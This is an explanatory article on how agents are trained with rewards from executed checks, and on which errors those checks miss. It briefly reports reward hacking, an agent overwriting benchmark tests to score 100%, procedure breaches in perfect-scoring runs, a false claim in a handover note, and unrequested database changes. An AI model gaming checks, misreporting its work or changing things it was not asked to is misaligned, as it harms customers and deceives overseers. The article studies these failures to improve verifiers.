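# Training language-model agents with rewards from executed checks: how it is done and which errors the checks miss

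## Agents, attempts and executed checks

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a developer connects it to other software, it can write a request to run a function. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. A model that acts and reads results in this way is called an agent, and companies use agents to write software and answer customers. One way to train an agent is to have it attempt tasks in a practice copy of the software and run a program that checks what it did. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed the check. Nobody has to demonstrate the task or read through the attempts, but training does not penalize mistakes that the program cannot detect.

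A customer asks an online shop's support agent to cancel order 1042 and refund the card she paid with. The agent has four functions, or tools: `get_order` shows an order, `get_refund_policy` shows the shop's rules on refunds, `cancel_order` cancels an order, and `refund_order` sends the money to a stated destination. A request to run a tool with particular arguments, such as `get_order(1042)`, is a tool call. The environment is the software the agent acts on, here the shop's database and the functions around it. The environment's state is the contents of the database at a given moment. The first two tools only read the state, while the other two change it.

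The shop is invented, but it resembles the simulated retailer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test. That retailer has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not, and it sees only what its calls return, never the database. Under a written rulebook, it must, among other things, check that an order is still pending and get an explicit yes from the customer before cancelling it.

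In most earlier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on language models, the model received a prompt and gave one response, and the episode ended. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision problem with a single step. An agent, by contrast, takes many steps. Each action can move the environment from state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent has to choose the next action from a partial view of the environment.

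A rollout (many papers say "trajectory") is one complete attempt at a task, from the customer's message to the agent's last reply, including every call and every result. The model being trained is called the policy, which in this field means a probability distribution over the next action given everything so far. Because the agent samples its actions from that distribution, rollouts of the same task can differ.

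The verifier is the program that runs a check and returns a score. For order 1042, it could open the database when the rollout ends and test whether the order is cancelled, whether the full amount was refunded to the original card, and whether every other record is unchanged. This is an outcome check because it examines the result of the rollout. A call check examines a single tool call, and a path check examines the history of actions. A verifier that relies on a language model's judgment is called a judge.

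### The training loop

Training repeats five steps.

1. Reset the environment. Each attempt has to start from the same state, with order 1042 pending and paid. If an earlier attempt has already cancelled the order, the next one has nothing left to do. At scale this takes some engineering. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to debug database queries, ties each rollout to its own database and uses a "dirty-aware lazy reset", which in ordinary database language means restoring a copy only if a rollout has altered it.

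2. Let the model act. The agent calls tools until it declares itself finished or reaches a limit. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, ran six rollouts of each task and allowed up to 40 interactions in each.

3. Run the check. Chen and colleagues trained in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps, including email, payments and shopping. Every AppWorld task comes with unit tests, small programs that each test one condition. They test that the requested changes happened, that nothing else changed, and that the agent's final answer is correct where the task calls for one.

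4. Turn the verdict into a reward or a selection. A reward is a number, perhaps 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; Chen and colleagues used the share of unit tests passed. Selection is cruder: keep the rollouts that passed and throw the rest away.

5. Update the model. After selection, the model learns to imitate the surviving rollouts, a method known as filtering. With rewards, the update raises the probability of what the model did in the better rollouts and lowers it in the worse ones, in proportion to the advantage, a measure of how a rollout scored against others on the same task. Only the tokens that the model wrote count in the update. The text that came back from the tools stays in the history as context.

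The loop then starts again with the changed model. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ that make

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x)]$$

as large as possible, where $x$ is a rollout, $R(x)$ is its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the rollouts that the policy produces. The customer's wishes enter this formula only through $R$.

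The subscript under the average matters too. Rollouts are on-policy if the current version of the model produced them. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers are tempted to make a large batch and update the model several times from it, but after the first update the remaining rollouts come from an earlier version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches and made one update from each, so only the first of every 16 updates was strictly on-policy. That run went well, but training may be less stable for agents that call tools. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to mix reasoning with running Python code. Training collapsed with four updates per batch, and fully on-policy updates made it stable.

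### Four attempts at order 1042

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the customer's request, each starting from a freshly reset database. The shop requires its agents to look up the refund policy before issuing any refund.

| Rollout | What the agent does | State at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens order 1042, reads the refund policy, cancels the order, refunds the original card | As requested | Pass |
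| B | Opens order 1024, which belongs to the same customer, notices the mistake, then does everything that A does | As requested | Pass |
| C | Opens order 1042, skips the policy lookup, assumes that the shop allows a full refund to the card (it does), cancels and refunds | As requested | Pass |
| D | Opens order 1042, reads the refund policy, cancels the order, refunds to store credit | Order cancelled, money in the wrong place | Fail |

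A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts an attempt that did not do the task correctly, and a false fail rejects an attempt that did. The verdicts on rollouts A and D are right. Whether the passes for B and C are right depends on what the task is. If the task is "reach this state", both rollouts did it, and the verifier was right to pass them. Each contains a wrong action, but the action is a harmless error because it changed neither the final state nor the answer. If the task is "reach this state and follow the shop's procedure", C did not do the task, and its pass is a false pass. B's pass is still correct, because opening the customer's other order breaks no rule.

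The number of false passes therefore depends on what counts as part of the task, as well as on the verifier. People who write outcome checks often leave the procedure out of the check but keep it in the agent's instructions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score on their test may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could process a return without the required confirmation and still leave the right database behind. Rollouts like C are common in practice. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 rollouts with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. Some of those breaches are slight, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

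False fails usually come from a check that is too strict. If the shop's database also held a log of every order the agent opened, and the verifier compared the whole database with a correct copy, rollout B would fail because of one extra log entry, even though the customer got exactly what she asked for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a real case that is harder to classify. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned, but the verifier failed it. That was a false fail if the task was to serve the customer within the rules as written, but a fair verdict if the task was to follow the rules as the designers meant them.

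### From unit tests to agents

Rewarding models for working results began with code, because programmers already had checks they could run. In the late 2010s, researchers used reinforcement learning to generate programs, mostly in small special-purpose languages. Language models that write ordinary Python needed a better training signal than similarity to a reference program, because a program can closely resemble a correct one and still not run. According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), a 2022 system called CompCoder rewarded code that compiled, and CodeRL went further by running the code against unit tests.

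*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the language model as the policy and sets four levels of reward: −1.0 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that runs but fails a test, and +1.0 for one that passes every test. The negative rewards distinguish between types of failure, so a program that runs but gives a wrong answer scores higher than one that does not compile.

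The current name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", came two years later in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models. The method replaced the usual reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score outputs, with a function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts included only mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Lambert and colleagues did not use code execution as a check, and they described their method as a simpler form of reinforcement learning with execution feedback. The gains were modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

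The method became famous for its effect on reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) dates the start of the trend to September 2024, when OpenAI released its model o1. DeepSeek then published a detailed recipe in January 2025. It rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and ran the model's code against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs, producing outputs that scored well without being good (reward hacking). By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, was calling training on verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" in making a language model.

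In all the work described so far, the model gave one answer and stopped. Earlier researchers had used reinforcement learning to train agents in text games and a simulated web shop, but Chen and colleagues, at Apple, believed they were the first to report doing so across many apps with a lasting state. Trained on only 24 scenarios, their 32-billion-parameter agent beat OpenAI's much larger o1 on AppWorld by 9 percentage points. The reward depended only on results, but the agent's way of working also changed. It consulted the documentation about 60% more often, and "assuming" and similar words became about 30 times rarer in its reasoning. In that environment, rewarding the outcome also discouraged the sort of guess that rollout C makes, presumably because such guesses were often wrong. The same reward would not discourage guesses that are usually right.

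Commercial demand has since moved the same way. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the startups that sell them training environments. The interviewees reported that mathematics and coding tasks came first, and that office work, such as filing reports or operating sales software, is now a major area of growth.

### Why run a check at all

The most obvious reason to use executed checks is cost. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. Paying people to grade them all would have been too expensive. With agents, nearly all the money goes to producing the attempt. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the language model that played the customer, at 2024 prices. Checking the result by comparing two small databases costs almost nothing.

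A program also gives the same verdict every time it checks the same final database, which neither a human grader nor a judge is certain to do. When a verdict looks odd, a developer can find the line of code responsible. Anthropic lists these advantages of code-based checks alongside some weaknesses. Such checks are brittle and fail valid solutions that do not match the expected pattern. They also lack nuance and are of limited use for some of the more subjective tasks.

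The third attraction, which matters most for agents, is that an executed check does not depend on what the agent says about itself. An agent can write "your refund is on its way" without having called `refund_order`, and a verifier that reads only the conversation cannot detect the missing call. *Learning What to Change* (2026) measured the difference between text and outcome for an agent that tutors students and keeps their learning records. Before training, the agent wrote text that met the content criteria in 169 of 180 attempts but left the records in the correct state in only 92. A reward based on the text would have scored nearly all the attempts alike, so it would have provided very little training signal.

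When the agent's words are part of the job, a check that ignores them can miss errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a case in which an airline customer insisted that she was a Gold member. The agent, running on GPT-5, looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still wrote in its handover note to a human colleague that she was Gold. It received full reward because the check confirmed only that the lookup took place and that the database was unchanged.

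## Checking individual tool calls

A check on the call `refund_order(order=1042, destination="original_card")` can be loose or strict, but the verifier needs more information for a stricter check. The strictest checks compare the call with a reference solution, which is a known correct way to do the task.

| Check | A call that fails it | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The request parses | A closing bracket is missing | The text of the call |
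| The function exists | `refund_customer(1042)` | The list of tools |
| The required arguments are present, with the right types | `refund_order(order=1042)`, with no destination | The tool's schema (a formal description of its arguments) |
| The call runs without error | A refund on an order that nobody has paid for | A working environment |
| The arguments match a reference | `destination="store_credit"` | A reference solution |
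| The order respects dependencies | A refund before the policy lookup | A reference solution that also records which calls must come first |

The first three checks need no running software. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such checks on 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system). Checking only whether a command parsed and whether the program it named was installed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. The share was half because the test had equal numbers of four kinds of error, two of which these checks detect by definition. Adding a check on options, the shell's closest equivalent to named arguments, raised detection to 95.8% but rejected 10% of the valid commands. All 198 wrongly rejected commands used real options that the checker had failed to extract from the programs' help pages. A team that writes its own tools has complete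 schemas and can avoid this problem.

### A reward built from call checks

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) combines nearly all of these checks in PROVE, a training system from IBM. Its environments are 20 servers, with 343 tools in total, that simulate services such as a bank, an email account and a shop. The servers keep state, so a transfer changes a balance, and each rollout gets its own isolated copy.

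A language model that writes practice requests tends to invent account numbers and names, and tool calls that use them fail. PROVE first uses each server's read-only tools to list what exists, for example accounts with money in them, and tells the model to write requests only about those. A language model acting as the teacher then works through each conversation on the live server, and its calls become the reference. The system replays every conversation on a freshly reset server and discards those in which more than 30% of calls fail, so a reference may still contain some failing calls. The final set has 13,517 examples. In 1,500 of them, a needed tool is missing and the agent should ask or decline. In another 1,122, the agent should make no calls, and the reward is 1 if it makes none and 0 otherwise.

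For the rest, the reward has five parts:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{validity}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{coverage}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{arg}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{efficiency}}$$

*Validity* gives each call a third of a point for naming a real function, a third for having the required arguments with the right types, and a third for running without error. The final score is the average over all the agent's calls.

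*Coverage* is the share of the reference calls that the agent made in an acceptable order:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} m(g)\,o(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of reference calls. The term $m(g)$ is 1 if the agent called the same function with all the same argument names, and $o(g)$ is 1 if every call that $g$ depends on came earlier. Neither term accounts for the arguments' values.

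*Name* is the share of the agent's calls whose function appears anywhere in the reference. Abdelaziz and colleagues added it because, in pilot runs, the models learned to write valid calls well before they learned to pick the right tools. *Arg* is the share of argument values that equal those in the reference, averaged over the matched calls.

*Efficiency* is a penalty for exceeding a budget of calls, $B$:

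$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls the agent made, $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the reference, and the penalty weight $\alpha$ and the slack $\beta$ are both 0.5. If rollout A, with its four calls, is the reference for order 1042, the slack adds two calls and the budget is six. An agent that makes nine calls is three over budget, so the penalty is $-0.5 \times 3/6 = -0.25$. The formula multiplies this by 0.15, so the agent loses 0.0375 from a total that can reach 1.3.

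Scored this way, rollout A of the shop's four gets 1.30. B opens the wrong order first but also gets 1.30, because its five calls are within budget. This assumes the verifier pairs the reference lookup with B's second lookup, not its first. C misses one reference call, the policy lookup, and gets about 1.18, or less if the reference marks that lookup as a prerequisite for the refund. D sends the money to store credit and gets about 1.29, because all its calls are valid and use the right functions and argument names, with only one wrong value. D is the only rollout that left the customer with the wrong result, yet it scores above C and above the group's average of 1.27. Training on these four rollouts alone would make refunds to store credit slightly more likely.

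Other ways of adding up partial credit can be even more lenient. *MATCH* (2026) describes "credit leakage", in which an agent earns reward for correct arguments even when it passes them to the wrong tool. An agent that calls `cancel_order(1042)` where the reference has `get_order(1042)` would earn reward for the correct number. Both *MATCH* and PROVE prevent this by comparing argument values only when the agent has called the right function.

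Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models for 350 steps, with 16 rollouts per task. They tested the models on τ²-bench, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and T-Eval, which scores skills such as planning and retrieval separately.

| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 → 29.0 (+10.2) | 25.0 → 28.6 (+3.6) | 76.7 → 78.2 (+1.5) |
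| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 26.9 (+0.9) | 25.8 → 29.3 (+3.5) | 78.8 → 80.7 (+1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 → 16.8 (+3.7) | 15.0 → 21.8 (+6.8) | 66.9 → 73.4 (+6.5) |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 → 33.5 (+0.1) | 24.9 → 31.3 (+6.4) | 73.5 → 77.9 (+4.4) |

Every score rose, though two of the BFCL gains are close to zero. Granite gained only 0.1 points on BFCL because losses on other kinds of task nearly cancelled a 6.5-point gain on tasks with a missing function. Qwen3-8B was unstable at normal settings, so it was trained at a twentieth of the smaller Qwen3 model's learning rate. Its reward hardly changed over the 350 steps, so its 3.5-point gain on τ²-bench is hard to attribute to the reward. The reward still seems to matter overall, because training the same models to imitate the same conversations lowered three of the four τ²-bench scores by 5 to 14 points.

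To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B six times with one part changed.

| Change to the reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| No coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| No call penalty | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| No name bonus | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| No value bonus | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
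| Call budget with no slack ($\beta = 0$) | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

The value bonus has the smallest positive weight, yet removing it lowered the score the most on τ²-bench, where the agent deals with customers and a wrong value can mean a wrong booking. However, none of these differences is reliable. When a different teacher model produced the training conversations, the same Qwen3-4B lost 6.4 points on BFCL, nearly as much as in the worst row of the table, and Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the teacher results as within noise.

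### Extra calls and call budgets

PROVE needs a call penalty because coverage is a form of recall, the share of wanted items that are found. An extra call may match another reference call and cannot undo an earlier match, so without a penalty, an agent that is unsure which tool it needs does best to try several. In the shop, it might open every order the customer has placed.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, let this happen in an experiment. Their tasks consist of $n$ sub-tasks, of which the agent solves $\hat{n}$ using $c$ calls. Rewarding recall alone, $\hat{n}/n$, made the number of turns shoot up until training collapsed. Rewarding precision alone, $\hat{n}/c$, taught the agent to make too few calls, and training collapsed later. Training was stable with the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1, which simplifies to

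$$F_1 = \frac{2\hat{n}}{n + c}$$

This penalty is much larger than PROVE's. If the shop's four reference calls are the sub-tasks, an agent that completes them in nine calls scores 8/13, or 0.62, whereas PROVE would deduct about 3% of the maximum reward. Rollout B, which makes one stray lookup, scores 0.89.

It is still unclear how strictly to penalize extra calls. In PROVE's ablation, a call budget with no slack did worse than no penalty on both BFCL and τ²-bench, and Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that hard tasks need some exploratory calls. Nobody has compared the two formulas on the same tasks. Some developers use a fixed allowance instead. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, subtracts 0.05 for each call beyond six. This rule is simple to write but gives a two-step task the same allowance as a six-step one.

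### Valid calls that a reference rejects

A reference records one way of doing the task, and there may be others. The shop's agent could read the refund policy before opening the order, or identify the card by its last four digits where the reference has `"original_card"`. A verifier that requires an exact match with the reference would fail both, although the customer would get her refund in both cases.

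Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, met this problem when they built 85 simulated environments with 842 tools. Independent lookups can come in any order, they note, and a parameter such as `limit`, which caps the number of results, can take many acceptable values. EnvFactory therefore masks argument values that do not affect correctness, and combines call matching with a comparison of final states:

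$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match the reference sequence, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the database ended up in an equivalent state, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes long sequences of calls. With $\alpha = 0.5$, rollout D can earn at most 0.5 because its final state is wrong. Rollout C gets 0.5 for the state plus credit for its matching calls, so it now scores higher than D, as it should.

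Xu and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$. BFCL accuracy peaked at 41.38% with equal weights and was lower with either part alone. State comparison alone presumably does worse because many tasks only ask for information, and a lookup leaves the state unchanged whether or not it was the right one. When Xu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly with the mixed reward, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 3 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks but lost 3 on τ²-bench. Results were better when the model first learned to imitate worked examples.

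COVERT, a system from Penn State and Amazon, avoids some of the ambiguity by controlling how its tasks vary. In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) start with simple tasks whose correct call and answer they know, then make them harder. Adding decoy tools, rewording the request, or burying the tool's response in irrelevant text leaves the original call and answer correct, so the verifier compares the agent's call and answer with them, ignoring argument order and trivial differences of type. Other changes make the original answer wrong. For example, if the stock-price tool now returns "Connection error", the agent should report the failure and not make up a price. A judge then decides whether the response meets that one requirement.

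The judge is a 7-billion-parameter model, and Xu, Li and colleagues have not systematically compared its verdicts with human judgments. The exact checks can also wrongly fail an agent that takes another valid route. COVERT's simulated environment adds to this problem because it holds a prepared response for the reference call and returns a generic error for calls it treats as incorrect. The agent therefore gets an error message that a real service would not have sent.

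References can also be wrong. In one of COVERT's published data samples, an editorial planning tool returns only a maintenance log, but the sample's answer describes a finished 12-week plan with 36 posts. If that answer is used as the reference, an agent that correctly reports receiving no plan will fail.

Training with COVERT raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench, another test of tool use. The model became better at recognizing when no available tool fits a request (69.3% to 81.2%) but worse at recognizing when one does (83.3% to 72.2%). Multi-turn scores did not improve, and Xu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the mock environment's lack of lasting state.

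In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), Vissa, Mane and colleagues at the company Centific show that hand-written rules can check tool calls in detail without a live service or a judge, but are easy to get wrong. They trained small models on imitations of Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's programs for tracking work and sharing documents, which take nested arguments. In one early rollout, the agent gave a ticket's parent as `"ABC-123"` where Jira requires `{"key": "ABC-123"}`, then sent several more incorrect versions. For tasks that involve both programs, the verifier gives 0.10 for each correct field and adds bonuses for reading a record before changing it. It subtracts 0.25 for a missing or malformed creation, 0.15 for a duplicate or an invented tool, and 0.05 for each call beyond six.

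A 4-billion-parameter model's average reward on the page-creation task rose from 0.35 before training to 1.00 after. Each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts and no separate test set, so the result shows little more than that a model can learn to satisfy the checks on those prompts.

Vissa and colleagues acknowledge two faults in a third scenario, in which the agent changes a ticket's status. Each call earned 0.25, up to a cap of 1.00, with no penalty for extra calls, and one rollout that changed the status nine times got full marks. The verifier also stored the correct status code as a number although the schema asked for text, so a model that followed the schema lost a bonus. The reward for the combined task is more careful, but it can still miss an error. Its positive parts add up to 1.35 before the cap at 1.00, so an agent that earned all of them but created one ticket twice would lose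 0.20 and still score 1.00.

### Calls that run and still go wrong

Running without error is the strongest check in the table that needs no reference, which makes it attractive for new tasks, but it shows only that the software accepted the call. Althoubi distinguishes three outcomes of an action. It succeeds if it has the intended effect. It fails cleanly if it has no effect and the agent learns of this, so the agent can try again. It fails silently if it takes effect in the wrong way or on the wrong target and raises no error.

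Silent failures are hard to count because counting them requires knowing the correct result. For each of 640 edits to 224 Python files, Althoubi therefore specified the intended final file in advance and expressed the edit in several formats. Althoubi then made small changes to the original file, to simulate someone else changing it between the agent's reading and its edit.

The rate of silent errors depended heavily on the edit format. Edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files when the code had shifted by one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the code they were replacing never changed the wrong code when the match had to be exact. If the quoted code was no longer there, the edit failed and the agent could try again. With approximate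 matching, 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts failed silently.

These figures describe edit formats under artificial disturbances, so they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all were valid. But the same mechanism applies to the shop, because an order number gives only a location, like a line number. A mistaken `cancel_order(1024)` therefore cancels the customer's other order and reports success. If the tool also required the order's total, a mistyped number would usually produce an error, and the weaker call checks would start to catch wrong targets.

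A call can also change after the agent has written it. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's calls, may reformat the text before it reaches the program. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from developers' everyday work with coding agents on Windows. The harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, special characters or long text. When it merged pairs of backslashes, 80.7% of the affected calls ran the wrong action without reporting an error.

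In a separate test, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save work with a given message, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. Training often takes place on Linux, where the problem is smaller. Harnesses that passed the command straight to the shell there altered none of more than 160,000 calls, though some that typed or rewrote the command did alter calls. When a harness alters a call, a verifier that checks the agent's text passes it, while one that checks the result marks the agent wrong for the harness's error.

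Lookups can also fail silently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured cases in 15 real services where the response was well formed and carried the standard success code but contained the wrong number. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) extends the term "silent failure" to responses that leave out something the task needs without disclosing the omission. In the study of real services, agents warned about a suspect result still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time, because they tended to supply a number anyway. Telling them that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer cut this to 18.2%, and having the harness withhold the suspect value cut it to 1.7%.

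## Checking the outcome

Outcome checks can detect some of the silent failures that call checks miss. For example, if the agent calls `cancel_order(1024)` when it should have cancelled order 1042, a check of the database at the end of the rollout will show that order 1042 is still pending. The result doesn't depend on which steps the agent took, so valid attempts that differ from the reference solution can pass.

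| What the verifier does | Where it suits | What it accepts that a reference-call check would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the final database with a target | The task changes records and has one correct end state | Lookups in another order, or a retry after an error |
| Runs a test suite on changed code | The task is to fix or extend a program | A fix in a different file or with a different method |
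| Inspects files | The task produces a report, a table or a configuration | The same file, whether the agent typed it or wrote a script to produce it |
| Matches an answer | The task asks for information and changes nothing | The right answer from a different set of lookups |

### Four kinds of outcome check

Developers usually produce the target for a database comparison by running the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database. This works well when only one end state is correct, as with a refund to the original card. If a customer wants to swap a shirt for any blue one in her size, several end states are correct, and a check against a single target rejects all but one of them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises developers to include every state that a successful attempt could reach.

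The alternative is to test whether the final state meets certain conditions. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the agent helps a customer fix a phone. A language model plays the customer and has its own tools to read the phone's status or switch off airplane mode. When the conversation ends, the verifier runs small functions that test, for example, whether the phone has service, so any repair that restores service passes.

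Coding tasks have too many correct edits to list, so the verifier runs tests on the edited program. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, uses the tests that came with the original developers' fix for each issue. Test suites like these can miss wrong fixes, and the agent may be able to tamper with them. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could insert a test that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

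File checks have to tolerate harmless differences, and the right tolerance is hard to set. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take place at a command line, runs its tests on the files the agent leaves behind. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, made 133 altered versions of correct results by cutting the reference script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Inspection by hand showed that 34 of these still met every requirement of the task and the other 10 were false passes.

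Other file checks examine too little. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, one verifier for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so an output that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another verifier, for a medical-style survival analysis, searches the agent's script for five text patterns and passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

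The simplest way to match an answer is to search the agent's messages for the expected text. Zhu and colleagues found that printing the entire database would be enough to pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. A search for "refundable" also matches "not refundable". A language-model judge can allow for differences in wording, but its verdicts are less consistent. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks, uses one judge for all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that this judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks and changed its verdict on identical input on 72 tasks.

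### Goal fields or the whole state

Whoever writes a state check must decide how much of the state to compare. Suppose the shop gives its agent a fifth tool, `update_address`, and the customer mentions that she is moving next month. In rollout E, the agent does everything it does in A and also changes the address on her account. She did not ask for this, and her other orders will now go to a house she has not moved into yet.

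| Record | Before | After rollout E | Goal-field check | Whole-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042, status | Pending | Cancelled | Required | Required |
| Order 1042, refund | None | Full amount to original card | Required | Required |
| Customer's address | Old house | New house | Not compared | Forbidden |
| Order 1042, last modified | 10:02 | 10:07 | Not compared | Exempt |
| **Verdict** | | | **Pass** | **Fail** |

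A goal-field check compares only the fields that the request names. A whole-state check also requires that nothing else changed. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes between the initial and final states, $G$ the changes that the task requires, and $W$ the changes that it permits, which include $G$. The goal-field check tests whether

$$G \subseteq \Delta,$$

and the whole-state check tests whether

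$$G \subseteq \Delta \subseteq W.$$

When the verifier compares the database with a single target, $W$ equals $G$. A larger $W$ is useful when the agent has to write text whose exact wording can't be predicted, such as the reason for a cancellation.

AppWorld's tests follow the stricter design, checking the requested changes, any extraneous changes and the answer. According to *ProST* (2025), people wrote the tests by hand, and an average task takes 9.8 calls, so an agent has many chances to change something it should not. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend that a state comparison include parts of the environment that the task gives no reason to change.

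A strict check can still have little effect on training if the reward is the share of tests passed. Under that reward, which Chen and colleagues used in AppWorld, a rollout like E would lose only the part that depends on the test for extraneous changes.

Whole-state checks also fail some attempts for changes the agent had a reason to make. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, describes a τ²-bench task in which a passenger complains about a delayed flight. The airline's rules allow a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, a GPT-5 agent concluded that it had to change the booking first, so it changed the flights and then issued the expected $150 certificate. It made both calls in the reference, so a check for those calls alone would have passed it. It scored zero because the flight change made the database differ from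 the target. Whether that was a false fail depends on how one reads the rule.

### Which differences to ignore

Many databases record the current time in a row whenever it changes, so two correct rollouts that run a minute apart never leave identical databases. The verifier has to ignore the columns that hold these times. Khurdi (*No Task Fails Every Time*, 2026) replayed identical actions on five fresh copies of a database and compared the results to find which columns to ignore. Only columns that recorded clock times differed. Record numbers were the same in every copy, so the verifier could use them to match each row with its earlier version. In an environment that assigns random record numbers, the verifier would have to match rows some other way.

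A column should not be exempt just because it holds a time. If the customer asks the shop to move a delivery to Friday, the delivery date is a goal field, while the time of the last edit is noise. Access logs are usually noise too, and comparing them would make rollout B fail.

Exempting a column that matters is harder to notice than forgetting to exempt one that doesn't. The check no longer detects errors in the exempted column, whereas a missing exemption makes correct attempts fail, which leads somebody to investigate.

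The list of permitted changes can also cause errors. For example, a rule might permit changes to "this customer's pending orders", and the agent might cancel order 1042 as requested. If the verifier applies the rule to the final database, the order is no longer pending, so the verifier reports the cancellation as forbidden. Khurdi therefore requires rules to identify records by something that never changes, such as the order number.

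Comparing the whole state takes little time at this scale. Khurdi's program exported 18 tables with 10,633 rows in 0.3 seconds. It first had to work around a limit in the environment's query tool, which returned only 100 rows of a table, without warning, unless the query set its own limit. Otherwise, the comparison would have skipped most of the rows in any large table.

### Damage that a goal check scored as success

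Khurdi built this comparison for AgentRelBench, which measures how often agents change things they should not. Its 20 tasks take place in simulated software for customer service and IT support. Every run starts from a fresh database, and the program compares the full state before and after the run with the task's list of permitted changes. Any other change counts as damage. The goal check uses separate database queries to test whether the agent completed the task. Nine models from six families made 2,128 runs.

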